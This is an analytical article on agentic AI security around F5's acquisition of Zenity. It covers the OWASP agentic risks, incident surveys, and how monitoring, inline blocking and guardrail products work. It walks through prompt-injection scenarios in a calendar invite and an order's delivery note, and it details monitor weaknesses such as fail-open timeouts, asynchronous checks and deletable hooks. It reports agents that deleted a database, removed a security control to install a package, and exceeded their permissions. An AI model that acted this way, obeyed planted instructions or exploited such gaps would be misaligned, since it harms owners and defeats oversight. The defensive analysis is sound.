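| Identity and privilege abuse (ASI03) | The agent reuses, extends or leaks access it has inherited | None named |
| Memory and context poisoning (ASI06) | Planted material changes the agent's behaviour long afterwards | An attack on the memory of Google's Gemini |
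| Rogue agents (ASI10) | The agent acts on its own, against its owner's aims, and may conceal it | Replit, whose coding agent deleted a customer's database |

The calendar attack starts as goal hijack. It becomes tool misuse when the agent opens the files and sends them out, and identity abuse because the agent uses the employee's access to do so. Memory poisoning would make the attack harder to clean up, because some agents keep notes between sessions. An instruction from an invite could end up in those notes and affect the agent's work weeks after someone deleted the invite.

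Anthropic's cases are harder to place in the list. Reusing a token is close to identity abuse, and the false tip might count as tool misuse, since that entry covers ambiguous prompts as well as poisoned input. The cases also resemble rogue agents in some ways, although none of Anthropic's four categories involves hiding what Claude did. The list groups risks by what goes wrong rather than by who caused it, so a company that finds "tool misuse" in its records still has to work out whether there was an attacker.

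The list is based on expert judgement and doesn't measure how often each problem occurs. In their announcement, Sotiropoulos and colleagues write that "These are not theoretical risks" and name an incident or a demonstrated attack for six of the ten entries. That is a reasonable basis for a checklist, but not enough for a company to decide which risk to spend money on first.

Zenity contributed to the list, but accounts of its role differ. Otto writes that Zenity Labs co-leads the project. The 2025 announcement names Sotiropoulos as chair and Katz as a co-lead. It lists Zenity's Michael Bargury as a member of the expert review board and a co-lead of a related standard for scoring AI vulnerabilities. Zenity may have taken on a larger role since then. Other reviewers came from Microsoft, Cisco, Oracle and the US standards agency NIST, so the list does not reflect only Zenity's view of the market.

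### How common are such incidents?

In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit organisation that promotes good practice in cloud security, 47% of respondents (about 209 of 445 IT and security professionals) said they had experienced a security incident involving an AI agent in the past year. The survey ran online in September and November 2025, and the results appear in *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026).

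Zenity commissioned and paid for the survey and helped write the questions. The alliance's analysts handled the data and interpreted the results. This arrangement is common in the security industry and doesn't make the answers false, but a sponsor's choice of questions can greatly influence a survey.

The bigger difficulty is that neither the press release nor the Cloud Security Alliance's *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026), the web page for the full report, defines "incident". One respondent might have counted a prompt injection that a filter blocked, and another only a leak of customer records.

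Another survey from the same organisation suggests how much such figures can vary. Five days after the first press release, the Cloud Security Alliance's *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026) put the share reporting agent-related incidents in the past year at 65%. According to The Paypers, a payments news site, that survey had 418 respondents in January 2026 and was commissioned by another security company, Token Security.

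Differences in the questions or in who chose to answer seem more likely to explain most of the 18-percentage-point gap than chance or a rise in incidents. Two random samples of this size from the same population would rarely differ by more than about 7 points. Incidents may have become more common between the surveys, but the surveys were only two to four months apart and each asked about a whole year.

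In the second survey, 61% of the respondents who reported incidents said the incidents had involved data exposure, and 43% said they had disrupted operations. If the 61% is right, about 40% of everyone surveyed had seen an agent expose data, although "exposure" could again mean anything from a file that the wrong colleague could open to a public leak.

In Zenity's survey, 53% of respondents also said that agents "occasionally or sometimes" exceeded their intended permissions, and only 8% said they never did. Kliger concluded that such violations were "routine for 9 in 10 organizations". He seems to have counted everyone who didn't answer "never". But "occasionally" doesn't mean routinely, and some of the remaining 39% may have said "rarely" or that they didn't know.

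The question about *intended* permissions is still useful because the access a company grants can be quite different from what it intends. If an administrator gives an agent access to a whole shared drive when it needs one folder, the agent can open the other folders without breaking any technical rule. Often nobody is in a position to notice. Only 15% of respondents said that more than three quarters of their agents had a defined owner, and without an owner it is hard to establish what an agent is supposed to do.

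Only 16% of respondents had high confidence in their ability to detect threats specific to agents, and 44% had little or none, so some who reported no incident may have missed one. 58% said that detection and response took five hours or longer, but an agent that follows a hidden instruction could send out a folder of files in minutes.

The 47% figure suggests that by late 2025 many security professionals believed their organisations had already had some kind of trouble with an agent. It doesn't measure the share of all companies affected, since the respondents may not be typical and several could work for the same employer. It also doesn't separate prompt injection from agents that overstepped on their own, so a company can't use it to estimate how many incidents a filter for malicious text would have prevented.

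## How does Zenity watch and restrain agents?

Suppose an employee at an online furniture shop uses Microsoft's Copilot Studio to build an agent that tells customers where their orders are. When a customer asks in the website's chat window, the agent looks up the order in a database and emails a delivery date. The agent only needs to read the database, but the employee connected it with an account that can also change and delete orders, because that was the account he had.

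Otto lists five functions in Zenity's product that might deal with this mistake: observability, posture management, authorization, detection and response, and endpoint security. Zenity's *AI Agent Security & Governance Platform* groups much the same features under three headings and adds exposure management, which tests whether an attacker could exploit the weaknesses Zenity finds.

Most of what outsiders know about these functions comes from Zenity. Customers use its technical documentation to set up the product, so they would soon notice errors. Its marketing pages contain broader claims and less explanation, and they differ from the documentation most on where Zenity can block an agent.

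### Finding the agent

Observability means finding a company's agents and recording their settings, tools and data. An administrator gives Zenity a key or login for each platform where employees build agents, and Zenity scans the platform. Its record of the shop's agent would include the agent's owner, its database and email tools, and the account it uses. Zenity says it also records how agents use memory and how they connect to each other.

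Zenity says this finds agents that the security team never approved. That is believable for Copilot Studio, because the platform has to keep track of the agents people build on it. An agent that an employee runs on a server he rents with his own credit card is much harder to find, because his employer has no connection to that server.

The scan needs a lot of access. Zenity's instructions for Salesforce require an account that can modify metadata, the settings that define how a company's Salesforce system works. Salesforce generally requires this permission even for programs that only read the settings, so Zenity may have had no narrower option. But someone who stole that account could change the settings.

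### Flagging the write access

Posture management should catch the employee's mistake before any customer uses the agent. The agent's instructions cover only looking up orders, which suggests that it doesn't need to change them. Deutscher gives almost the same example, an agent that can modify a database it only needs to read.

The shop's agent has a second problem. Anyone can open its chat window, and it can delete orders. Zenity's documentation for Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building agents, describes a check for "toxic combinations", such as an agent that anonymous users can talk to and that can take destructive actions.

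There is good evidence that Zenity sells checks of this kind. In its March release notes, Zenity (2026) lists new rules on excessive access, including one called "Agent has many privileged identities". Zenity's *Stop Agent Risk Before Deployment* claims more broadly that the product evaluates agents on every type of platform before they go live.

When a rule finds a problem, Zenity can start a playbook, which is a series of automatic responses. Zenity's *Platform User Guide* gives an example for a risky data connection:

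1. Email the person who made the connection.
2. Wait seven days and email again.
3. Wait another seven days and delete the connection.
4. Email to say that it is gone.

After each wait, the playbook checks whether the problem still exists. The guide also suggests a stricter playbook for live systems, which deletes the connection first and emails afterwards. Neither suits the shop very well, because the slow playbook would leave the agent able to delete orders for two weeks, and the fast one would stop it from looking up any orders.

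The actions listed in the guide include stopping an automation and deleting a connection, but not changing an agent's write access to read-only. For that, a database administrator would have to give the agent a new account. This is the best fix because the database would then reject every change the agent attempted, and the shop wouldn't need Zenity to spot a bad one.

### Turning a sentence into a rule

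If the database team can't get to this until next month, the administrator can use Zenity's authorization function to set a limit in the meantime. She types something like "the order agent must not change or delete orders", and an AI assistant drafts a rule. The draft might name the agent, the database tool and the forbidden operations, and tell Zenity to block any match. According to Zenity's *The Runtime Boundary for Autonomous AI*, she can review and edit the draft, and the software warns her if it duplicates or contradicts an existing rule.

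The finished rule is a guardrail outside the agent, though Zenity calls it a "boundary" and uses "guardrail" only for limits on what a model generates. Even if an attacker persuades the agent's model to change an order, the rule still forbids the change. The weak point is the translation from English into a rule. If the shop keeps returns in a separate table, the assistant has to guess whether "orders" includes them, and the administrator has to catch a wrong guess.

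In *Why Every AI Agent Needs a Runtime Boundary*, an article on Zenity's site, Wise recommends first running a new rule in a mode that records matches without blocking them. This would help if the administrator added a second rule against sending order details outside the company. The agent's whole job is to email customers, so every delivery date it sent would match the rule. She would see the problem in the first day's records and could drop the rule before it blocked any emails.

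A list of approved email domains wouldn't help the shop much either. Zenity offers a check that flags messages to any domain the customer hasn't listed, but the shop would have to list Gmail, and an attacker can easily get a Gmail address.

Zenity describes how two unnamed customers use such rules. A financial services firm requires every agent to have a registered human owner, and an agent can't act if its owner's account is deactivated. An asset manager blocks all its agents from calling certain outside domains, which its network filter had missed.

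Zenity's marketing and Deutscher's article mention the plain-language assistant, but the user guide describes a more manual process. Administrators switch ready-made rules on or off, change each rule's severity, and apply stricter sets of rules to live systems than to test systems.

### Checking an action before it happens

Now suppose a customer hides an instruction in an order's delivery notes, telling the agent to send the next ten sofas to his address. The agent reads the note while looking up the order and prepares to change ten other orders. Detection and response is the function meant to stop prompt injection like this. In Copilot Studio, the check works as follows:

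1. Before the agent uses the database tool, Copilot Studio sends Zenity the proposed change. According to Zenity's *Inline Prevention*, it also sends the chat history, the output of earlier tools and the agent's reasoning for the call.
2. Zenity checks this material and answers "allow" or "block".
3. If Zenity allows the change, the agent carries on. If Zenity blocks it, the agent stops and tells the user that it has blocked the message, according to Microsoft.

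The output of earlier tools would include the delivery note, so Zenity could see where the idea of moving the sofas came from. The agent's reasoning is weaker evidence, because a model that has been tricked may still give a plausible reason for its next action.

According to Microsoft, if Zenity takes longer than one second to answer, the agent goes ahead as if the action had been approved. This design is understandable, because if agents stopped instead, a fault at Zenity could halt every agent its customers had connected. But the shop's rule against changing orders would not apply while Zenity was slow or offline, whereas a read-only database account would still block changes. Zenity lists the feature as available, although Microsoft's documentation described it as a preview not meant for production use.

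In Copilot Studio, Zenity checks only tool calls. If the agent promised a customer a free sofa in the chat, it would not be using a tool, so Zenity could not stop it.

### What does "intent" mean?

Zenity's *See the Threat, Stop the Action* calls the product "intent-aware". In practice, this means the software infers an agent's purpose from its settings, instructions and past behaviour, then compares that purpose with what the agent is doing now. SiliconANGLE's *Israeli startup Zenity bags $125M in funding* (2026) similarly describes the product as working out each agent's business purpose and monitoring whether the agent's actions fit the company's policies and permissions.

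For the shop's agent, the comparison might look like this:

| Evidence | What it suggests | The attempted change |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The agent tells customers where their orders are | Doesn't fit, because no customer needs it to move other people's sofas |
| Settings | The agent can read, change and delete orders | Fits |
| Past behaviour | It reads one or two orders per conversation and has never changed one | Doesn't fit |

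The settings are misleading because of the mistake that made the attack possible. Software that relied on them too heavily would treat changing orders as part of the agent's job. Past behaviour can mislead too, because the first change an agent makes after the shop gives it a new task will look as unusual as an attack.

In Zenity's documentation, *AI Detection & Response* describes a narrower comparison, defining "intent breaking" as behaviour that deviates from the user's request. This would catch the sofa attack, because the customer whose question set it off only asked about a delivery. But if a customer openly asked the agent to delete a rival's order, the agent could follow the request and still act against the shop's wishes. Zenity therefore also needs to compare behaviour with the agent's purpose, though its other checks for destructive actions might catch that deletion.

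According to the documentation, Zenity uses AI models to detect intent breaking and runs these checks asynchronously, so the agent doesn't have to wait for them. The agent's activity usually reaches Zenity within minutes. A check that finishes after the database has accepted the change can warn the shop but can't prevent the change.

A warning may be enough to stop the sofa delivery if somebody reads it before the van leaves. It is little use after an agent has deleted records that the shop can't restore. In *An Agent Doesn't Need to Be Hacked to Delete Your Database*, Zenity also argues that software has to stop an irreversible action before it happens.

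Zenity's documentation says its blocking product can use the whole conversation to stop attacks that unfold over several steps, though this varies by platform. Wise says about a third of Zenity's ready-made rules check for such sequences, such as an agent reading sensitive data and then trying to send something out. But the documented list of things Zenity can block doesn't include intent breaking, so the claim that it judges intent in time to stop an action goes beyond its documentation.

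### Blocking one action or shutting down the agent

Deutscher says Zenity blocks the individual action or shuts down the whole agent, depending on how severe the breach is. Blocking the change to the ten orders would leave the agent free to answer other customers. Shutting it down would protect the orders from further attempts, but nobody could use it to ask about a delivery. If shutdowns were automatic, an attacker could cause one by making the agent break a rule. Wise says companies should keep the shutdown for active incidents rather than use it for a single flagged action.

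The technical documentation describes a less automatic process. Zenity calculates the severity of a threat from the potential impact and how certain it is that the threat is real. A high rating means that people should investigate immediately. If the shop also wants an automatic response, it can set up a playbook that starts whenever Zenity finds a problem of a certain severity.

The playbook's actions depend on the platform. The user guide lists actions for Microsoft's low-code apps and automations, such as stopping an automation or blocking everyone except the main owner from an app. It doesn't list one for shutting down an AI agent. Zenity may well offer this on some platforms, but the evidence comes from marketing and news reports.

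### What investigators can see

After the attack, the shop would want to know how a delivery question led the agent to change ten addresses. Zenity divides an agent's work into steps, such as a user's message, a data retrieval, a tool call or a request to another agent. For each step, it records the time, the user, the agent and the application the user was working in. Deutscher reports that Zenity logs every step of the reasoning that led to a breach and identifies the session that launched the agent.

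Zenity keeps these records for three months but doesn't store the text of messages, the details of tool calls or pieces of files, which it examines in memory and then discards. If an investigator needs to read the delivery note, Zenity fetches it again from the platform where the agent runs. Not storing this content leaves one fewer copy of customers' private data to steal. But if someone has deleted the original, the investigator may know that the agent read a note but not what was in it.

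Wise also recommends that customers record every decision to allow or block an action, along with the rule behind it, and send severe or ambiguous cases to a person. Following this advice would create a lot of work for the shop if many cases were ambiguous.

### Agents on employees' laptops

The shop's agent runs in Microsoft's cloud, so Zenity's endpoint function wouldn't cover it. But the engineer who maintains the order database might use Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, on her laptop. If she keeps the database password in a file there, Cursor's agent may be able to read it and change the orders directly. The checks in Copilot Studio wouldn't detect this.

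Zenity connects to such agents through hooks, which are points where the agent's software pauses to run another program. The Cursor integration works this way, and administrators can send the scripts to every developer's machine from one dashboard. Zenity's *Secure the Coding and Personal Agents Already Running on Your Endpoints* also describes a gateway for tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Zenity says it can block or change a dangerous tool call through either route, and that it runs suspicious code in an isolated environment to see what the code does.

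In an example on the same page, a security control stops an agent from installing a malicious package, so the agent deletes the control and installs the package anyway. Zenity says it catches this. But hooks run on the same laptop as the agent, so the shop would also want to know what prevents an agent from deleting the hooks. Zenity promises boundaries that an agent can't talk its way around, which is different from preventing it from deleting the hooks.

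### Which connections can block?

Zenity depends on the maker of each platform to let it in. The table shows what its documentation described, mostly as of June 2026.

| Where the agent runs | How Zenity connects | What the documentation describes |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Copilot Studio | The platform asks Zenity before each tool call | Blocking, for tool calls only |
| Azure AI Foundry | Zenity checks prompts and responses | Blocking |
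| Cursor | Hooks on developers' machines | Blocking |
| Claude Code | Not yet available | "Coming soon" |
| Agents that companies build themselves | The agent sends its steps to Zenity's API | "Allow" or "deny" answers, with reasons |
| ChatGPT Enterprise | Zenity reads activity through OpenAI's Compliance API | Monitoring and detection |
| Salesforce Agentforce | Zenity connects to the company's Salesforce system | Monitoring and detection |

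When a company builds its own agent, its developers have to write the code that sends each step to Zenity and enforces the response. This can give them more control than they would have on someone else's platform. But if they forget to connect a tool this way, Zenity can't check what the agent does with it.

Zenity asks OpenAI for permission to read and delete workspace data in ChatGPT Enterprise. Deleting a conversation might remove a secret that an employee had pasted into it, but only after the fact. In writing about its Claude integration, Zenity distinguishes logs, which help a security team understand what happened, from controls, which decide whether an agent may act. By that standard, its documented connections to ChatGPT Enterprise and Agentforce provide something closer to logs, plus threat detection.

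Zenity makes a much broader claim in its marketing, "One rule, every platform, no gaps". It says a customer can write a rule once and have it enforced on Copilot, ChatGPT Enterprise, Agentforce, Amazon's Bedrock, coding agents and agents the company built itself. Some of the difference between the marketing and the documentation may be a matter of timing. By July, the marketing page for endpoints listed Claude Code among the agents Zenity could control, so the company may have finished that integration after it last updated the documentation. "Enforced" could also mean that Zenity applies the same rule everywhere but on some platforms can only raise an alarm. A customer who needs to stop an agent should ask Zenity to demonstrate this on the platform in question.

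Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, says in Zenity's *Scaling Microsoft AI Agents Securely* that outside controls usually can't work within an embedded AI system unless its vendor gives the security company access. Microsoft has done this for Copilot Studio, but could change the terms later.

F5 acknowledges the same limit in arguing for the purchase. "Zenity alone can enforce to the extent of its integrations," Anand wrote in a blog post quoted by Otto, who adds that agents rarely stay on one platform.

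The furniture shop would run into this as soon as its agent passed work to another agent. Suppose a customer wants a refund, and the shop's agent in Copilot Studio passes the request to a second agent that the shop built in Agentforce. Zenity could check the request before it left Copilot Studio, and it might record the handover, but on the documented evidence it could only report what the second agent did next. If the shop banned automatic refunds above $500, Zenity might alert the shop a few minutes after an agent had paid out $5,000. The shop could instead set the $500 limit in its payment system, which would stop the refund whichever agent requested it. That works for a simple maximum, but a payment system can't detect whether a $400 refund was prompted by the customer or by an instruction hidden in a delivery note.

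## What would F5 add by inspecting the traffic?

F5 addresses the refund problem by checking the request where it arrives. If the furniture shop puts an F5 proxy in front of its payment system's API, every refund request has to go through that proxy, whether it comes from Copilot Studio, Agentforce or a member of staff. F5 wouldn't need Microsoft's or Salesforce's permission, because the shop controls that end of the connection.

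A proxy is a program or device that receives a message, reads it and decides whether to pass it on. Inline enforcement means making that decision before the message reaches its destination. If the proxy blocks a refund request, the payment system never receives it, so the shop has no payment to reverse.

But the traffic through the proxy might contain only an order number, an amount and a set of credentials, so the proxy would have no more information than the payment system about what prompted the refund. KBY Technologies' *F5 Zenity Acquisition* repeats two remarks that F5's chief executive, François Locoh-Donou, made to the news site GovInfoSecurity. He said that a product that understands an agent but can't control it can only sound an alarm, and that "control without context risks blocking legitimate work". The first remark is a little unfair to Zenity, which can already block actions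 on some platforms, but the second describes F5's problem fairly.

### What a proxy can read

Agents increasingly reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and F5 describes the exchange on its community site roughly as follows:

1. A tool server sends the agent's program a list of its tools.
2. The program sends the model this list and the user's question.
3. The model chooses a tool.
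4. The program calls the tool.
5. The tool server returns a result.
6. The program passes the result to the model, which uses it to prepare an answer.

A proxy in front of the tool server can inspect the list of tools, the calls and the results, but not the user's question. A proxy in front of the model can inspect the question, the model's choice and any results that the program passes back. A company that wants to check the whole exchange therefore needs a proxy in both places.

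BIG-IP can do the first job. According to F5's *Model Context Protocol on BIG-IP*, it can inspect, change or delete messages as they pass. Suppose the shop offers its payment system to agents as a set of tools. BIG-IP could reject a badly formed call or block the refund tool, and F5's example setup would log the decision. It could also remove the refund tool from the list of available tools, as F5's *Managing Model Context Protocol in iRules* explains, so that the tool's description never reaches the model.

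In a more elaborate F5 example, BIG-IP identifies the caller by a digital certificate, checks the tool's name against a list of forbidden tools, and monitors how often the caller makes requests. An attacker who had stolen only an access token would fail the certificate check. These examples rely on iRules, which are scripts that run on BIG-IP, so the shop would need somebody to adapt and maintain them.

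None of this detects a malicious sentence in a delivery note. F5 has written that web application firewalls, which look for known patterns of attack in web traffic, are ineffective against prompt injection, and that API security can't stop an attack that obeys the API's rules. F5's *MCP Protocol Protection Guide* promises help against "injection attacks", but this probably means older kinds, such as database commands typed into a search box.

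F5 has a separate product for prompt injection, AI Guardrails, which works in front of the model. NGINX's *Secure LLM traffic with F5 AI Guardrails* describes two checks, one on the prompt before the model receives it and one on the response before the sender receives it. If either check fails, the sender gets an error message.

The product also blocks any prompt that is too large to inspect in memory. Copilot Studio, by contrast, lets an action go ahead if Zenity takes more than a second to respond. Blocking is safer, but an agent that loads a very long contract could get an error even if the contract is harmless.

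### What F5 had already bought

AI Guardrails came from CalypsoAI, a company founded in 2018 with major operations in Dublin. F5 announced in September 2025 that it would buy CalypsoAI for $180 million, mostly in cash. CalypsoAI also did red teaming, testing customers' AI systems for weaknesses with more than 10,000 new attack prompts a month. F5 introduced the two products as AI Guardrails and AI Red Team in January 2026, according to Techzine (2026).

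In June 2026 F5 bought SurePath AI, a Colorado company that looks for AI use in network traffic, including use that the security team hasn't approved. Entrepreneur India's *F5 Acquires SurePath AI, Launches AI Security Platform for CISOs* reports that F5 didn't disclose the price. A company can redirect its AI traffic through SurePath AI's software, or have the software examine traffic "out of band", away from the route the messages take. The second method can find an unapproved chatbot without slowing anyone down, but it can't stop a message that has already passed.

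F5 launched its AI Security Platform the same day it announced the purchase. The platform covers AI models, agents and the agents' tool calls, and it keeps an audit trail.

F5 (2026) said at the launch that the platform classified AI activity by intent, so that security teams would know "not just what is running but why". Less than six months later, Kunal Anand, F5's chief product officer, wrote that "F5 alone can enforce, but without agent context." The two statements are hard to reconcile unless they mean different things by intent. SurePath AI works from network traffic, which might show that somebody is using a model to write code or summarise a document. Zenity can also look up the agent's settings, owner and permissions. Even so, the June description now seems to overstate what the platform could do.

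KBY Technologies reports that Futurum, an analyst firm, counts Zenity as F5's fourth AI-related purchase since June 2025. The other three are CalypsoAI, SurePath AI and probably Fletch, a startup F5 bought in 2025. Fletch used AI agents to gather intelligence about threats, according to GIXtools' *F5 grabs agentic AI startup Fletch to bolster security platform*. If Fletch is one of the four, only three of the purchases are about protecting AI, since Fletch used AI to help security teams with their ordinary work.

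The count also depends on which acquisitions qualify as AI-related. SecurityWeek lists two more F5 acquisitions from 2025, MantisNet and LeakSignal. F5 has completed three of the four that Futurum counts, since it doesn't own Zenity yet.

### The calendar attack with one product or both

In the earlier example, a calendar invite contained a hidden instruction to leak files and passwords. Suppose the employee's company built the agent itself and has F5 proxies in front of both the model and the file store.

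| Product | What it knows | What it could stop |
|---|---|---|
| F5 alone | The text sent to the model and each request for a file | The hidden instruction, if a guardrail recognises it, and any request that breaks a fixed rule |
| Zenity alone | The agent's purpose, owner, tools and usual behaviour | The request for passwords, if the agent's program asks Zenity first |
| Both, as planned | All of the above | A request that doesn't suit this agent, even if the guardrail missed the instruction |

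With F5 alone, a lot depends on whether the guardrail recognises the attacker's instruction. If it doesn't, the model reads the invite and asks for the files. The proxy at the file store then receives a valid request from an employee who is allowed to open them. F5 might still catch the attack when the agent sends the passwords out, because AI Guardrails also checks the model's responses for sensitive data.

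Anand's phrase "without agent context" slightly understates what F5 could learn from the traffic. Programs usually send the agent's instructions to the model along with the user's question, so a proxy in front of the model can read both. It could infer that summarizing tomorrow's meetings doesn't require passwords. But it couldn't determine whether this agent had ever opened the password file before, or who was responsible for it, and the proxy at the file store wouldn't receive the user's question.

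Zenity alone would be more likely to detect that the request is odd. Whether it could act in time would depend on which tools the company's developers had connected to it. If they had connected the calendar but not the file store, the files would be gone before anyone read the alert.

Otto reports that with both products, the agent could still read the invite and finish its job while F5 blocked the hidden instruction. F5 could cut the instruction out of the invite before the model reads it, which again requires recognising it. Or F5 could let the model read the whole invite and then refuse the request for passwords, because Zenity's record shows that this agent only summarises meetings. The second method is more promising because it doesn't depend on how the attacker worded the instruction.

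Inspecting the traffic would still miss an attack that resembles the agent's normal work. If the agent often attaches documents to replies about meetings, a hidden instruction to attach the salary file to one more reply might look routine. F5's plan to inspect traffic inline would also make false alarms more disruptive. If an employee asks the agent for last quarter's budget for the first time, ten minutes before a board meeting, a monitoring product would send the security team an unnecessary alert, but an inline product could block the request and leave her without the budget.

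### The feedback loop

F5 plans to use telemetry from the traffic it sees to train the models Zenity uses to recognise unusual behaviour. In turn, F5's controls would use Zenity's description of each agent as the baseline for that agent's normal behaviour. Deutscher reports that the engineering work will concentrate on Zenity's detection models.

In the furniture shop, Zenity's record might show that the order agent reads one or two orders per conversation. F5's proxy in front of the order database's API would also receive calls from every other agent and program, including ones that Zenity doesn't monitor. If any agent or program began reading 500 orders a minute, Zenity would have a new example of unusual behaviour, and F5 could slow or stop the calls.

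This only works if the companies can match an agent in Zenity's records to its traffic in F5's. Zenity records an agent by its name and platform, while F5 sees a certificate, a token or a network address. In F5's example, each team or service has its own certificate, so five agents belonging to one team could look identical. An agent that uses an employee's login would look like the employee. The companies would need a common identifier that travels with each request and that an attacker can't copy.

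Learning from live traffic also carries a risk. If an attacker was already copying ten orders an hour when F5 started collecting telemetry, Zenity's models might learn that this was normal. Somebody has to check the training data, or the models need another source of information about what the agent should be doing. The agent's written purpose would help if it is accurate.

Data that matches Zenity's records with F5's traffic may also be scarce at first. KBY Technologies, citing GovInfoSecurity, reports that Zenity has more than 50 enterprise customers. Only those that also route agent traffic through F5 could provide both records of the same action. F5 could train on its other customers' traffic, but without Zenity's record of what those agents were meant to do, F5 would find it harder to tell a mistake from a new task.

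### Traffic that never reaches F5

An agent can do its whole job inside another company's cloud service. Microsoft 365 Copilot might read an invite from Outlook, open a file in SharePoint and send an email through Exchange, all on Microsoft's servers. No F5 device sits between those services, so F5 would have no traffic to inspect. If the calendar attack happened there, F5's product would add nothing to what Zenity's could do alone.

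The same goes for an Agentforce agent that works only with Salesforce records. F5 would see the traffic if the agent called an API that the customer had put behind an F5 proxy, such as the furniture shop's payment system. For anything that stays within Salesforce, the customer would have to rely on Zenity's monitoring.

Inspecting traffic would also miss some of what agents do on laptops. According to F5's *Model Context Protocol on BIG-IP*, BIG-IP handles two ways of carrying MCP messages, both over the web protocol HTTP. MCP also lets an agent start a tool as a program on the same machine and exchange messages with it directly. A coding agent that deletes a folder this way sends nothing over the network except its conversation with the model. An F5 proxy in front of the model might detect the decision to delete the folder, but it would not see the deletion.

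F5 partly addresses this by letting other companies' products use its checks. MuleSoft, which makes software for connecting business systems, has built a gateway that sends each prompt and response to F5's Scan API and acts on the result. A customer can use AI Guardrails this way without putting an F5 device in the path. But the other company has to build the connection, and Zenity is limited by the same dependence.

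SurePath AI can detect an employee's unapproved use of ChatGPT if the traffic crosses the company's network or the company redirects it. But it can't monitor what a cloud service does after the request arrives.

It is hard to estimate how much traffic F5 would miss. Techzine reports F5's finding that 78% of organisations run AI inference themselves rather than relying entirely on models operated by others. A company can put a proxy in front of a model it operates, but F5's coverage depends on the share of agent actions that involve such models, which this figure doesn't measure. An organisation with one small model of its own and 10,000 employees on Copilot would count towards the 78%.

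Locoh-Donou told Alspach in July that the vast majority of companies using AI rented the processors, largely from the big public clouds. A company can run its own model on rented processors and put F5's software in front of it, so this is consistent with the 78%. He expects some large companies to build their own AI infrastructure, which would bring more traffic within F5's reach, but he said that not every company would.

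### Encryption, delay and privacy

A proxy has to decrypt encrypted traffic to read it. This is fairly easy for traffic to the furniture shop's own API, because the shop can give the proxy its encryption keys. It is harder for traffic to an outside service such as ChatGPT. The shop would have to set up its employees' laptops to trust the shop's own certificate, so that the proxy could stand in for the real site. Some applications reject such certificates and stop working.

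The proxy then handles decrypted passwords, tokens and customer records, which makes it worth attacking. *F5 BIG-IP APM CVE-2026-94127* (Jack, Suriq, 2026) reports that attackers were exploiting a flaw in BIG-IP's access management module in September 2026. The flaw let them run code without logging in, but only on devices that customers had set up to issue access tokens. Otto has also reported on five exploits for NGINX, one of which could take over the machine behind the web server. This kind of risk would be new for a company that adds a proxy just to monitor its agents, but not for one that already uses BIG-IP or NGINX.

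Checks also take time, and the delays add up more for agents than for chatbots because agents make many calls for one task. If a job needs 20 calls to the model and each prompt and each response takes F5 a quarter of a second to check (an assumed speed), the checks add ten seconds. An employee might not notice that in a five-minute job, but a customer waiting in the shop's chat window probably would. Looking up a tool's name in a list is much quicker than running a classifier on a document. In its guide to MCP protection, F5 promises to maintain "expected application performance", which a customer could test with its own traffic.

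How much privacy a customer gives up depends partly on where the checks run. An HR agent's prompts may include medical notes, and an employer may not want to send them to yet another company. F5's *AI Guardrails* offers the full product on a customer's own premises, even on a network with no connection to the internet. This works well for the guardrails but not for the feedback loop, because Zenity is a cloud service. A customer on an isolated network couldn't send it telemetry or receive updated descriptions of its agents. Unless F5 made a version of Zenity's models that customers could run themselves, those customers would have to do without the loop.

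### Can two products share one policy?

Targeted News Service reports that F5 promises to protect users, models and agents "with one set of controls". KBY Technologies says F5 intends to enforce Zenity's boundaries in the traffic path, before requests reach the apps, APIs and models that agents call. It also argues that the four purchases have not yet become a single product, and the existing products support that view.

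The shop doesn't allow its order agent to change or delete orders. In Zenity, that rule names an agent and a tool in Copilot Studio. At the database's API, F5 would see only a request to update a record, without the name of the agent or the tool. The combined product would have to work out which requests the rule forbids and apply it only to the order agent, because the warehouse staff still need to change orders.

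F5 would also have to handle the difference in speed between the two products. Zenity's check for departures from the user's request can finish minutes after the action, and F5's proxy can't hold a request for that long. The most likely solution is for Zenity to send F5 a short description of each agent in advance, such as "reads orders, never changes them", so the proxy could check requests against it almost immediately. This would work for the order agent, but the proxy would lack most of what Zenity knows about a particular conversation.

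The two companies also handle records differently. F5 promises a complete audit trail of every AI interaction on its platform, while Zenity discards the text of messages after examining it. A customer who chose Zenity partly because it discards that text would want to know which approach the combined product will follow. F5 may also have to merge two inventories, because its AI Gateway already has a central registry of agents and tools.

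F5's handling of CalypsoAI gives a rough timeline for this. F5 expected to complete the purchase by the end of September 2025, introduced AI Guardrails and AI Red Team in January 2026, and launched the combined platform in June. At the same pace, an F5 version of Zenity would appear between April and July 2027, and a combined product in the last few months of the year. It could easily take longer, because CalypsoAI's guardrails can check a prompt or response by its text, but to stop the $400 refund, F5's proxy at the payment system would need data showing that the request began with a delivery note that an agent read in Copilot Studio.

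## How well do defences of this kind work?

Even if F5's proxy had that data, it would still have to judge correctly which refunds to stop. Nobody can measure how often it would be right, because F5 and Zenity haven't built the combined product. But a testing company has measured part of what F5 already sells, and researchers have tested methods that resemble both companies' products.

### Tests of Zenity and F5

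There appears to be no public independent test of how many attacks Zenity stops. Zenity reports that a Fortune 20 technology company fixed 90% of its vulnerabilities within four months. That is a good result for the customer, but it measures how quickly people acted on Zenity's warnings. Zenity also cites reports in which two analyst firms, Latio and SACR, praise the range of platforms it covers, but that range doesn't show how well it protects them.

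F5 has published more. It hired SecureIQLab, a testing company in Austin, Texas, to attack AI Guardrails, its product for checking prompts and responses. F5 (2026) reported in March that the guardrails had blocked 19,356 of 19,679 malicious inputs, or 98.36%. The scores for individual categories included these:

| Category | Blocked |
|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 99.33% |
| Unauthorised use of tools and APIs ("excessive agency") | 98.68% |
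| Leaks of sensitive data | 99.01% |
| Harmful or biased content | 99.67% |
| Toxic output | 99.72% |
| Unsafe output | 95.7% |

According to F5's *AI security with evidence* (2026), SecureIQLab tested the guardrails by attacking an OpenAI model. The guardrails clearly helped, since the model recognised only 13% of the attacks as adversarial without them. F5 paid for the test and says it had no part in designing or running it, but it could probably have withheld a bad result.

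The same article describes the 99.3% as the score for *direct* prompt injection, in which the attacker types into the chat. The calendar invite and the delivery note are both indirect attacks, so F5's best-known number may not cover the kind of attack the company gives as a reason for buying Zenity. F5's descriptions also don't mention attacks on an agent that was doing a job with real tools.

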